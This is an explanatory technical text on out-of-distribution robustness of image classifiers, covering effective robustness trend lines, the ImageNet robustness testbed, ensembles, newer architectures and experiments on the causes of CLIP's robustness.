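A good fit can also be misleading. In a hypothetical two-class task, suppose the background matches the class in 90% of ID images, 80% of mildly shifted images and 10% of images in a test that reverses the correlation between background and class. A classifier that uses only the background has those same accuracies, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time on all three sets.

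| Invented classifier | ID accuracy (%) | Mild shift (%) | Reversed link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 | 75 | 75 |

On the mild shift, the classifier with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, so the trend slopes upwards. Many classifiers that mix the two habits in different proportions could form a clear baseline, and the background-only classifier would lie on it, giving it an effective robustness of zero. An intervention that made it judge by shape would have a relative robustness of −5 points on the mild shift but +65 points on the reversed one.

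Some popular test sets resemble the mild shift. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a benchmark for spurious correlations, notes that the FMoW test images were taken years after the training images but do not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. FMoW also has a very good linear fit, at 0.984. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) draws a similar distinction for standard domain generalisation benchmarks, which test models on a new style or source of image. In these benchmarks, the features that identify the source are not correlated with particular classes, so relying on them does not lower accuracy the way relying on a misleading background would. These points about how the tests were built do not prove that any given model on the line uses a shortcut, but they do mean that a straight line cannot rule it out.

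### How often ID accuracy still works

Despite these failures, the broadest comparison suggests that ID accuracy is a reasonable guide to OOD accuracy. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) retrained nine ImageNet-pretrained network designs on other tasks and tested the resulting networks, over 31,000 in total, on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. When OOD accuracy was plotted against ID accuracy, some pairs gave a rising line and others gave a vertical line, a flat line with very low OOD accuracy, or a shapeless cloud, but none gave a falling line.

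They then ranked the networks by several measures and checked how well each ranking matched the ranking by OOD error. ID error was the best single predictor available from ID data. Calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to adversarial examples added little once ID error was known. Averaged over the tasks, the nine designs ranked in the same order by ID error and OOD error, apart from ties. Accuracy on other OOD datasets predicted OOD accuracy better than ID error did.

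Teney and colleagues dispute the finding that OOD accuracy does not fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their replotted Camelyon17 results give good reason to think that Wenzel and colleagues' choice of models hid some cases where it does. Both findings can hold, since better designs may do better on both test sets while a single network loses OOD accuracy late in training. But effective robustness needs more than a good ranking, because knowing that one model will probably beat another OOD is not enough to predict a model's accuracy to within a point or two. Wenzel and colleagues found a relation that tight for the ImageNet shifts, but not across their more varied tasks.

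### Checks before trusting a value

The scatter plot matters more than R² because it shows how widely ordinary models with nearly the same ID accuracy scatter around the line. A wider range of accuracies raises R² without bringing any model closer to the line. For example, if models typically miss the line by 0.1 on the logit scale, R² is 0.99 when their predicted values have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.80 when the standard deviation is 0.2. The plot should mark pretrained models, repeated runs and different stopping points separately, since one line through all of them can hide several trends.

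A reader should then check whether a model helped select the pictures in either test set, how many independent scenes, slides or cameras each set contains, and whether the training data included near-copies of the ID pictures. If the worry is that models rely on a particular shortcut, the residual needs support from a test that breaks or reverses that shortcut. If the ordinary models form no usable trend, it is better to ignore the residual and compare raw OOD accuracies over repeated runs with and without the intervention, using the same rule for when to stop training.

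## What 204 ImageNet models showed about robustness interventions

To check whether robustness interventions work on new pictures, Taori and colleagues gathered 204 trained ImageNet classifiers and scored them in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They concluded that the interventions of the time brought "little to no improvement" under natural shifts. The evidence for this is strong for new photographs of ImageNet's classes but much weaker for drawings, paintings and other renditions, where some interventions produced large gains.

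### The models and the tests

The paper's text lists 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data, a total of only 194. Its appendix lists all 204 and labels 88 of them as standard. The ten extra models are probably ResNet-50 networks that the team trained on all or part of ImageNet, since they are the only standard models listed without a citation.

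Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic. They include 20 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, nearly all in two file versions and at several strengths. They also include four adversarial attacks and a copy of the ImageNet test set with the textures of paintings. The other conditions are natural shifts.

The 86 networks with an intervention belong to a few families, and the paper's list of results gives their effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2.

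| Intervention | Networks | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur filters inside the network, against small movements of the picture | 27 | −0.56 to +0.50 |
| Adversarial training, or smoothing with random noise | 16 | mostly −0.5 to +0.6 |
| Training on corrupted pictures (noise, blur, fog and others) | 14 | −0.83 to +1.49 |
| AdvProp | 9 | −0.25 to +0.75 |
| CutMix, Mixup or Cutout | 7 | −1.22 to −0.39 |
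| Training on rotated pictures | 6 | −0.05 to +1.23 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment or both | 4 | −0.53 to +0.73 |
| Training on pictures with painted textures | 3 | −0.04 to +1.40 |

AdvProp trains on clean images and adversarial examples together but normalises them separately inside the network. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, Mixup blends two images, and Cutout blanks out a patch. AugMix combines several altered copies of an image. DeepAugment makes distorted copies of an image by passing it through an image-to-image network with perturbed weights.

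### New photographs

Small gains are easiest to detect on ImageNetV2, where the accuracy trend fits almost perfectly, and hardest on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, where the fit is weakest.

Most values in the table are no larger than the differences between ordinary models. Every intervention network with a ρ above +1 point has an ImageNet accuracy of 68.5% or less, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. At accuracies this low, a positive ρ may reflect damage to the network, since mixing in random guesses also raises ρ. Among the networks above 76% accuracy, no intervention without extra data exceeds +0.75. The negative values for CutMix, Mixup and Cutout are weak evidence of harm, because one ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.77 points below the line.

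The larger gains in effective robustness among accurate models came from extra training data, but a larger training set did not reliably improve it. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes is 2.1 points above the trend line, several ResNeXt networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures are about 1.5 points above it, and EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) is 1.1 points above it. NoisyStudent learned from ImageNet and from unlabelled pictures in JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. But a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M is 0.23 points below the line, and five networks from Google's BiT family, trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, are 0.3 to 1.4 points below it.

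Comparing each network with an ordinary one of the same design shows which gains are useful. The last column estimates relative robustness (τ), the change in OOD accuracy, from the listed values of ρ and the ImageNetV2 line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

| Network and what changed | ID accuracy (%) | ρ (points) | Estimated τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram pictures | 79.3 → 82.7 | −0.34 → +1.59 | +6.2 |
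| ResNet-101, JFT-300M | 77.4 → 79.2 | +0.01 → −0.23 | +2.0 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 78.3 → 76.2 | +0.27 → +2.09 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-50, motion-blurred pictures | 76.1 → 67.5 | −0.36 → +1.49 | −7.7 |

The Instagram network improves on both measures. About 4 of its 6 points come from higher ImageNet accuracy and about 2 from moving above the line. The ResNet-152 has the highest ρ among the accurate models, but it probably classifies ImageNetV2 no better than an ordinary ResNet-152. Motion blur makes the network clearly worse.

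Most of the accuracy drop remains even with the useful gains. The trend predicts that a model with EfficientNet-L2's ImageNet accuracy will lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5.

The YTBB-Robust anchor frames are a partial exception, since several ResNet-50 networks trained on corrupted images improved on both measures there. Training on JPEG compression gave ρ = +5.4 and τ = +6.3, and training on a mixture of noise, contrast changes, blur and compression gave +4.8 and +5.0. Video frames often have blur and compression, so these gains could be real. But the set is small and has the noisiest trend, and the same networks did not improve consistently on the other natural shifts.

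### Neighbouring video frames

The stricter, every-frame video test uses accuracy on the anchor frames as the ID accuracy. Adversarially trained networks are well above the trend, with effective robustness averaging +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames look nearly alike, and adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction when pixels change slightly.

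The networks gave up accuracy for this stability. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and also lost slightly on YTBB-Robust, at −0.7. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) was the only network trained on extra data to combine high accuracy with a substantial gain, at +2.4 and +7.4 points on the two sets.

On ImageNet-A, the interventions made little difference once the baseline allowed for the bend that the filtering produces.

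### Synthetic robustness as a predictor of natural robustness

Many of these interventions work well on the altered images they were designed for. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has an effective robustness of +14.2 points on corrupted ImageNet images, but −0.08 points on ImageNetV2.

To test whether this is typical, Taori and colleagues fitted separate trends for the synthetic tests and calculated the Pearson correlation between the non-standard models' synthetic and natural effective robustness. This correlation is 1 if the two values rise together in a perfect line and 0 if they have no linear relation. On ImageNetV2, it was 0.24 for the average over corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

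The paper's appendix has nearly the same values for ImageNetV2. Its figures for the other tests show that whether any intervention beats the in-distribution accuracy trend depends on the natural shift.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
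| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, every frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, every frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Synthetic robustness is therefore almost uninformative about performance on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, but it is informative about performance on video. The high correlations between robustness to attacks and results on the every-frame tests come from the adversarially trained networks, which have the accuracy loss described above.

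A correlation also does not mean that training against a corruption will help. In one version of the test, resistance to altered brightness correlates at 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, among the highest for any single corruption. Yet the ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness is 0.28 points below the ImageNetV2 line.

Ignoring ID accuracy can make transfer look much stronger than it is. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu et al., 2019) reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and robustness to changes in colour. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They point out that more accurate networks do better on both tests, which produces a correlation even if neither kind of robustness causes the other. The two teams also prepared their videos differently, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

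A ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, allows a direct test of the causal claim. It loses about 1% of its accuracy when saturation changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On video, it loses 18% and the ordinary network loses 19%. Training on altered saturation evidently did little to help with the other changes between video frames.

### Renditions as the main exception

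On ImageNet-R, several networks trained only on ImageNet are far above the line.

| Network | ρ on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|
| Best network with extra training data | +29.1 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | +22.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | +11.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | +10.2 |
| EfficientNet with AdvProp | +7.5 |

Feature denoising adds blocks that smooth a network's internal signals, with the aim of removing the disturbance an attack causes. The denoising network in the table also has a relative robustness of +5.7 points, so it classifies more renditions correctly than the network it came from. Its effective robustness is higher, at 22.7 points, because it is less accurate than the original network on ordinary photographs (ID accuracy). If the original network was on the trend line, that loss cut the predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R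 by about 17 points.

The AdvProp network has a smaller ρ but the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any network trained without extra data, at 57.8%. Part of its lead over the DeepAugment networks comes from its EfficientNet architecture, which is more accurate on ImageNet to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that AdvProp is the better training method.

A likely reason these methods help with renditions but not with ImageNetV2 is that a painting or sculpture keeps an object's shape but changes its texture and fine detail. Corruptions and attacks change fine detail too, so a network that learns to rely less on it should do better on renditions. Relying less on fine detail gives little advantage on ImageNetV2, which contains photographs with ordinary textures.

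Among networks with an intervention other than adversarial training, effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R have a correlation of 0.76, which supports this explanation. Across all the non-standard models the correlation is only 0.35, partly because extra training data can help with renditions without making a network especially resistant to corruptions. Datasets collected from the web may contain renditions. Taori and colleagues could not tell how many were in the Instagram dataset, so they asked its makers.

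### Why "no intervention works" goes too far

Without extra training data, none of the changes to architecture or training method in the testbed gave a consistent gain across the natural shifts. However, the ImageNet-R results alone show that at least one intervention can beat the trend. Extra training data is also an intervention, and on photographs the Instagram networks improved on both measures.

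A model with zero effective robustness can still gain accuracy under shift. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp has 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, 9 points more than a ResNet-50. On the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 should be about 12 points higher than the ResNet-50's. Someone choosing a classifier would want that gain, even though nearly all of it is a move along the trend.

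The testbed also contains no network trained with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error on the worst of several possible data distributions, because Taori and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet. It has no domain generalisation algorithms either. These train on pictures from several labelled sources and try to learn what the sources have in common. There is little reason to expect that including them would have changed the result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and ordinary training did as well or better.

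Finally, most of the models were trained only once. Ordinary ResNet-50 runs differ by more than half a point on ImageNetV2, so a method with a true gain of half a point could easily appear to have no effect. The comparison could therefore detect large gains on photographs but not small ones.

### Larger networks and more pretraining

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 39 models and 23 robustness metrics and reached a similar conclusion about the tests. They tried to identify which of 12 families a model came from, first using only its ImageNet accuracy and then adding robustness scores. Most scores helped little. Scores on newly collected pictures or video were the most informative, and scores on altered ImageNet pictures were less useful.

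They were more optimistic about scale. They trained a large ResNet on up to 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes. Long training on all 13 million images cut OOD error by 20–30% on most test sets compared with short training on 1 million. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network cut error by a further 5–20%.

This seems to conflict with the BiT networks in the 2020 testbed, which were trained on the same full collection and fall below the ImageNetV2 line. The results differ mostly because Djolonga and colleagues report the fall in raw error, which includes any gain that the trend would predict from higher ImageNet accuracy. They argue that scale helps OOD accuracy disproportionately, but a larger percentage gain on a shifted set can still be a move along the line, particularly where the line is steep. Their results support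 using more data and larger networks but don't establish effective robustness.

A simpler change, correcting for object size, also helped on some test sets. Classifiers usually train on random crops, which make objects look larger than they do in the uncropped test pictures. Raising the test resolution, or briefly retraining with the test-time cropping (a method called FixRes), improved many networks substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but only slightly on ImageNetV2. On the first two sets, part of what looked like weak recognition was this size mismatch. The best-resolution results are optimistic because the team chose the resolution using the shifted test set itself. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-50 with FixRes stays about 0.7 percentage points below the trend line even though its ImageNet accuracy rises from 76% to 79%.

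### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. This could plausibly beat the trend, because if the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, averaging might cancel some of them out. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on the 78 standard ImageNet models and 137 models trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained five copies each of ten CIFAR-10 designs and three ImageNet designs, and combined four copies at a time.

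The ensembles were more accurate than their members on both ID and OOD images, but they stayed on the same trend as single models. This held for ImageNetV2 and for CINIC-10, which fills the CIFAR-10 classes with downsized ImageNet images. Separate lines fitted to ensembles and single models had coefficients within 1% of each other. Combining different architectures of similar accuracy did not help, and neither did three methods that imitate an ensemble within one network.

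In the most informative comparison, Abe and colleagues tested an ensemble of four small ResNet-18 networks against one wider network with almost the same overall error in its predicted probabilities. They measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each picture, and the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ID pictures and 0.76 on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. Averaging predictions is a reliable way to gain accuracy, but the ensemble and the wider network mostly improved on the same pictures, which is why neither left the line.

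The result covers large neural networks, and Abe and colleagues caution that ensembles of much weaker learners may behave differently.

### Newer networks and augmentations

Comparisons published since 2024 do not overturn the 2020 result for new photographs, although none covers the same range of interventions and natural shifts. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence, listing ImageNetV2 accuracies for two newer architectures, ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and a small vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches).

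| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Predicted (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 75.4 | 63.1 | 63.2 | −0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.9 | 70.7 | 71.1 | −0.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.8 | 72.1 | 72.3 | −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | +0.1 |

The predictions again use the line from Andreassen and colleagues, which is based on models from 2019 and earlier. All four newer networks are within half a point of that line.

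Larger kernels, the windows of pixels that a convolutional network processes at each step, may be an architectural exception. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) enlarged the kernels of ConvNeXt-T from 3 to 51 pixels wide. The largest kernels added little ImageNet accuracy but improved the robustness scores more. Effective robustness could produce this pattern, but so could a steep trend like the one on ImageNet-A, where a small ID gain predicts a large OOD gain. The paper did not fit a trend that would distinguish these explanations.

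In a more controlled experiment, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) altered the attention structure of vision transformers, meaning the pattern of which patches influence which. The threshold for an effect, set in advance, was a change of 1 percentage point in mean effective robustness. At matched accuracy, effective robustness did not change in step with the structure. The largest change in structure covered only half the distance between the two kinds of trained network studied, so a more drastic change could still matter.

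*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest recent testbed, with 326 models, but it uses a different measure, OOD accuracy divided by ImageNet accuracy. This ratio does not remove the trend. On the hypothetical trend line used earlier, an ordinary model that improves from 76% to 80% ID accuracy raises its ratio from 0.84 to 0.86 while staying on the line.

Their findings still fit the ImageNet-R exception. Adversarial training raised the ratio but significantly lowered ImageNet accuracy, and image-text models had strong OOD scores. All five of their OOD sets change the style or medium of the picture, through renditions, sketches, painted textures, edges or silhouettes. The gains are therefore weak evidence of robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

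Recent work on augmentation mostly leaves open the question of robustness to natural shifts. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) found that several methods, including AugMix, beat plain training overall, but it tested mostly on corruptions and attacks. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that some augmentations outperformed large pretrained models when the training data had no spurious correlations. This second paper compared raw accuracies, so an augmentation could have scored higher by making the network more accurate in general.

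## Why CLIP rose above the trend: five candidate causes tested

The most robust of the accurate networks in the 2020 testbed were about 2 points above the ImageNetV2 trend. In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which was nearly 6 points above that trend and did far better still on renditions, sketches and household objects. But CLIP differed from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its training images, its training task and its use of text, so the result alone did not show which difference produced the gain.

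### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP learns from images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. OpenAI's version used 400 million pairs. CLIP has two networks: an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector and away from the vectors of other texts.

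OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, describes the task as picking out the text that really belongs to an image from 32,768 randomly sampled ones. These texts come from the same batch, the group of pairs that the model processes in one step. Let uᵢ be the vector of picture i and vⱼ the vector of text j, both scaled to length 1. Their match score is

sᵢⱼ = k × (uᵢ · vⱼ)

where k is a number that the model also learns. The loss for picture i, which training tries to make small, is

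−ln( e^(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text. A second loss does the same for each text, using the pictures in the batch as the options, and training minimises the average of the two. Suppose that in a batch of three, a picture scores 5 with its own text and 3 and 2 with the others. The right text gets a probability of 84%, so the loss is 0.17. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,768 texts would have a loss of 10.4. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it compares matching pairs with mismatched ones, and it needs no fixed list of classes.

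To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each text into a vector, and CLIP picks the class whose vector best matches the picture's. An ordinary classifier also has a vector for each class, made up of weights in its last layer, but it has to learn these from labelled examples. CLIP can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures, which makes it a zero-shot classifier.

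### The same ImageNet accuracy, very different results elsewhere

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model, which uses a large vision transformer as its image encoder, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
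|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Because the two models have equal ID accuracy, the difference in each row is also their difference in effective robustness. This is only approximate for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, because models with equal accuracy across all 1,000 classes may differ on the classes these sets cover. On ImageNetV2, the line fitted by Andreassen and colleagues predicts 64.2% for a model with this ID accuracy. The ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line, and CLIP is 5.9 points above it.

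The ImageNet-A figure exaggerates CLIP's advantage over the ResNet-101, because ImageNet-A was built from images that a similar model, ResNet-50, misclassified. The ImageNetV2 gain is the smallest in the table but perhaps the most surprising, because very few interventions had moved accurate models off that trend line before.

Radford and colleagues found large gains in effective robustness for all their zero-shot CLIP models, with the models closing up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. The models included ResNets and vision transformers of various sizes. According to Fang and colleagues, neither architecture nor size affected the models' robustness, so the explanation had to be something the CLIP models shared.

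OpenAI suggested that models trained on ImageNet are less robust because they can learn regularities that hold only in ImageNet, which a zero-shot model can't do because it never trains on that dataset. When the researchers trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points but average OOD accuracy fell slightly, as this explanation would predict. Yet Radford and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown that ImageNet training causes the robustness gap. CLIP's varied data or its use of language could also have made it robust, with or without later training on ImageNet.

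### Training-set size

Fang and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes: the number of training images, the training distribution, language during training, language at test time and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out dataset size as the cause by citing earlier evidence that models trained on random subsets of a dataset stay on the same line. If this holds for OpenAI's data, a CLIP trained on a random 0.3% of the 400 million pairs, about as many images as ImageNet has, would be far less accurate but still on the same raised line. Dataset size would then explain CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but not its position above the trend.

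The argument depends on the subset being random, because a random subset keeps the full collection's mix of pictures, while a small dataset assembled separately may not. Larger collections also tend to include more kinds of pictures, so collecting more data may still change effective robustness.

### Language during training

A fair test of language needs two models trained on the same pictures, one with captions and the other with class labels. No suitable dataset existed, so Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the text that originally accompanied ImageNet pictures. An older release of ImageNet lists a web address for each of its 14.2 million pictures. The team kept the Flickr addresses in the 1,000 standard classes, which gave 642,147 pictures, and obtained their titles, descriptions and tags from Flickr. They then removed pictures outside the standard training set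 and those with profane text, which left 463,622 pictures with both a class label and their original text.

The text accompanying 94% of the pictures includes the class name, but the captions are otherwise informal. For example, one picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and its description is mostly an aside about telephones.

The team trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder with one extra layer on the labels. Using all the pictures, the caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%. Comparing raw OOD accuracy would therefore favour labels, whatever the effect on robustness. But the team also trained on random subsets of the pictures, which produced label-trained models whose ID accuracy was about the same as that of the caption-trained ones.

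| Trained on | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, 60% of pictures | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Labels, 20% of pictures | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

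On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the caption-trained models do slightly worse than label-trained models with similar in-distribution accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the two groups follow roughly the same trend and that neither comes close to OpenAI's CLIP.

ObjectNet is a partial exception. At both ID accuracy levels in the table, the caption-trained models score about 2 points higher on ObjectNet than the label-trained models, which is a large gap when scores are only 4% to 9%. On the logit scale the lead is 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 1.7 for OpenAI's CLIP over the ResNet-101 on the same test set. Captions may therefore explain a small part of CLIP's gain on ObjectNet.

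The training recipes also differed. The caption-trained models made 32 passes through the data, while the label-trained models made 90 and used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). These differences alone probably did not produce the caption-trained models' lead on ObjectNet. When the team kept the contrastive training but replaced each caption with a template such as "a photo of a" plus the class name, the model scored 50.5% on ImageNet and 13.9% on ObjectNet. The label-trained model in the same comparison scored lower on ImageNet, at 48.7%, but higher on ObjectNet, at 15.7%.

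These captions are few and messy, so a text encoder might have learned too little from them. To check, Fang and colleagues paired a new image encoder with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from all 400 million texts, and trained the pair on ImageNet-Captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they froze the text encoder so that training could not change it. OOD accuracy rose only about as much as the trend predicts. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the image encoder was learning to match text vectors shaped by OpenAI's full dataset.

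Finally, the team tested whether adding captions to all of ImageNet helped. A CLIP model trained with templates alone reached 76.6% ImageNet accuracy, close to an ordinary ResNet-50, and behaved like an ordinary classifier under distribution shift. Adding the available captions in several ways gave between 76.0% and 76.9%, so at this scale free text was no better than the class name, even for ID accuracy.

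### Changing the pictures

The ImageNet-Captions experiments kept the pictures the same and changed the text. Fang and colleagues tested the training distribution by using different pictures and removing most of the language. They chose YFCC-15M because a CLIP trained on its Flickr photographs and captions rises above the ImageNet trend. If a model trained on the same photographs without a text encoder rises as far, language during training is not the cause.

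Their alternative has two stages. The first trained a network on the YFCC-15M photographs, without their captions, using SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give the copies similar vectors while keeping the vectors of different pictures apart.

For the second stage, the team turned captions into labels by simple word matching. They kept a photograph only if its title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, or a synonym for it, and used that class as the label. A photograph whose caption mentions a walk across church ruins would be labeled "church". This left 1,694,125 photographs, 11.4% of the set, spread very unevenly across 953 classes, with from 1 to 280,351 photographs in each. The team then trained the SimCLR network on these labels as an ordinary classifier.

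With labels this crude, the classifier's accuracy depended on how it was trained. An early version reached 15.0% on ImageNet when training sampled photographs at random and 32.1% when it sampled equally from all classes. Making five passes through the data instead of one lowered the 32.1% to 27.1%, probably because the network began to fit the wrong labels. The final version, which added synonyms and stronger image augmentation, reached 35.7%.

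| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pictures and captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels from caption matching | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The classifier without a text encoder has 1.1 points lower OOD accuracy, but its ID accuracy, measured on ImageNet, is also 2.2 points lower. On a trend with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, that ID drop would correspond to an OOD drop of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the observed drop.

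We can use the label-trained ImageNet-Captions models to estimate how much the training images themselves affect a model's effective robustness. The estimates below interpolate between those models to find the average OOD accuracy expected at each ID accuracy. They assume that the YFCC-15M averages cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the four test sets in the paper's main comparison.

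| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average OOD (%) | Expected from ImageNet pictures with labels (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions, captions | 31.5 | 11.7 | 12.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-Captions, captions, OpenAI's frozen text encoder | 38.3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| YFCC-15M, CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 | +4.5 |
| YFCC-15M, SimCLR and matched labels | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 | +4.5 |

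Changing the pictures adds about 4.5 points, with or without a text encoder, while changing only the text paired with ImageNet's pictures makes almost no difference on average. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the YFCC-15M models use a vision transformer and the ImageNet-Captions models use a ResNet-50, but architecture made little difference among OpenAI's own models.

Language still helped in this experiment, because the labels came from captions. Fang and colleagues describe this effect as indirect. They attribute the model's robustness to the wide range of web pictures it was trained on, and captions let developers use those pictures without paying anyone to label them.

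### Prompts at test time

CLIP also uses language when it classifies, so its robustness might come from well-chosen descriptions of the classes. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred combinations of descriptions on a trained CLIP, changing nothing else. They used OpenAI's templates, bare class names, or class names surrounded by one to ten random words. They took the names from OpenAI's list, the dictionary database WordNet, or both, and allowed up to four synonyms per class. They also varied the number of templates from 1 to 80, with CLIP averaging the vectors that the templates produced.

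Prompt wording substantially affected accuracy. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses produced the same rise. No wording gave a real improvement in robustness.

But all of these prompts contain a class name, so the experiment tests the wording, not whether CLIP needs text at all. The SimCLR classifier does test this, because it uses no text when it classifies. Its effective robustness is similar to that of CLIP trained on the same photographs.

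Language at test time helps when a test set's classes do not match ImageNet's. YTBB-Robust has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" have to count as "person". CLIP can be given the class name "person" directly. Radford and colleagues found that giving CLIP each test set's own class names raised its accuracy by 26.9 points on YTBB-Robust, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2.3 on ObjectNet. Accuracy did not change on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-A. The gains come from class names that fit the test set better, so they cannot explain CLIP's lead on the test sets that use ImageNet's own classes.

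### Contrastive losses

If comparing matching and mismatched pairs by itself produced robustness, it should also do so when models are trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues tested several methods that learn by comparing altered copies of ImageNet's pictures, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. These methods alter and group the pictures in considerably different ways, but all had little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

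These methods compare images with images, while CLIP compares images with text. The models trained on ImageNet with template captions did use CLIP's loss, and they followed the same trend as the ordinary classifiers. This includes the model with 76.6% ImageNet accuracy, about the same as OpenAI's best zero-shot model.

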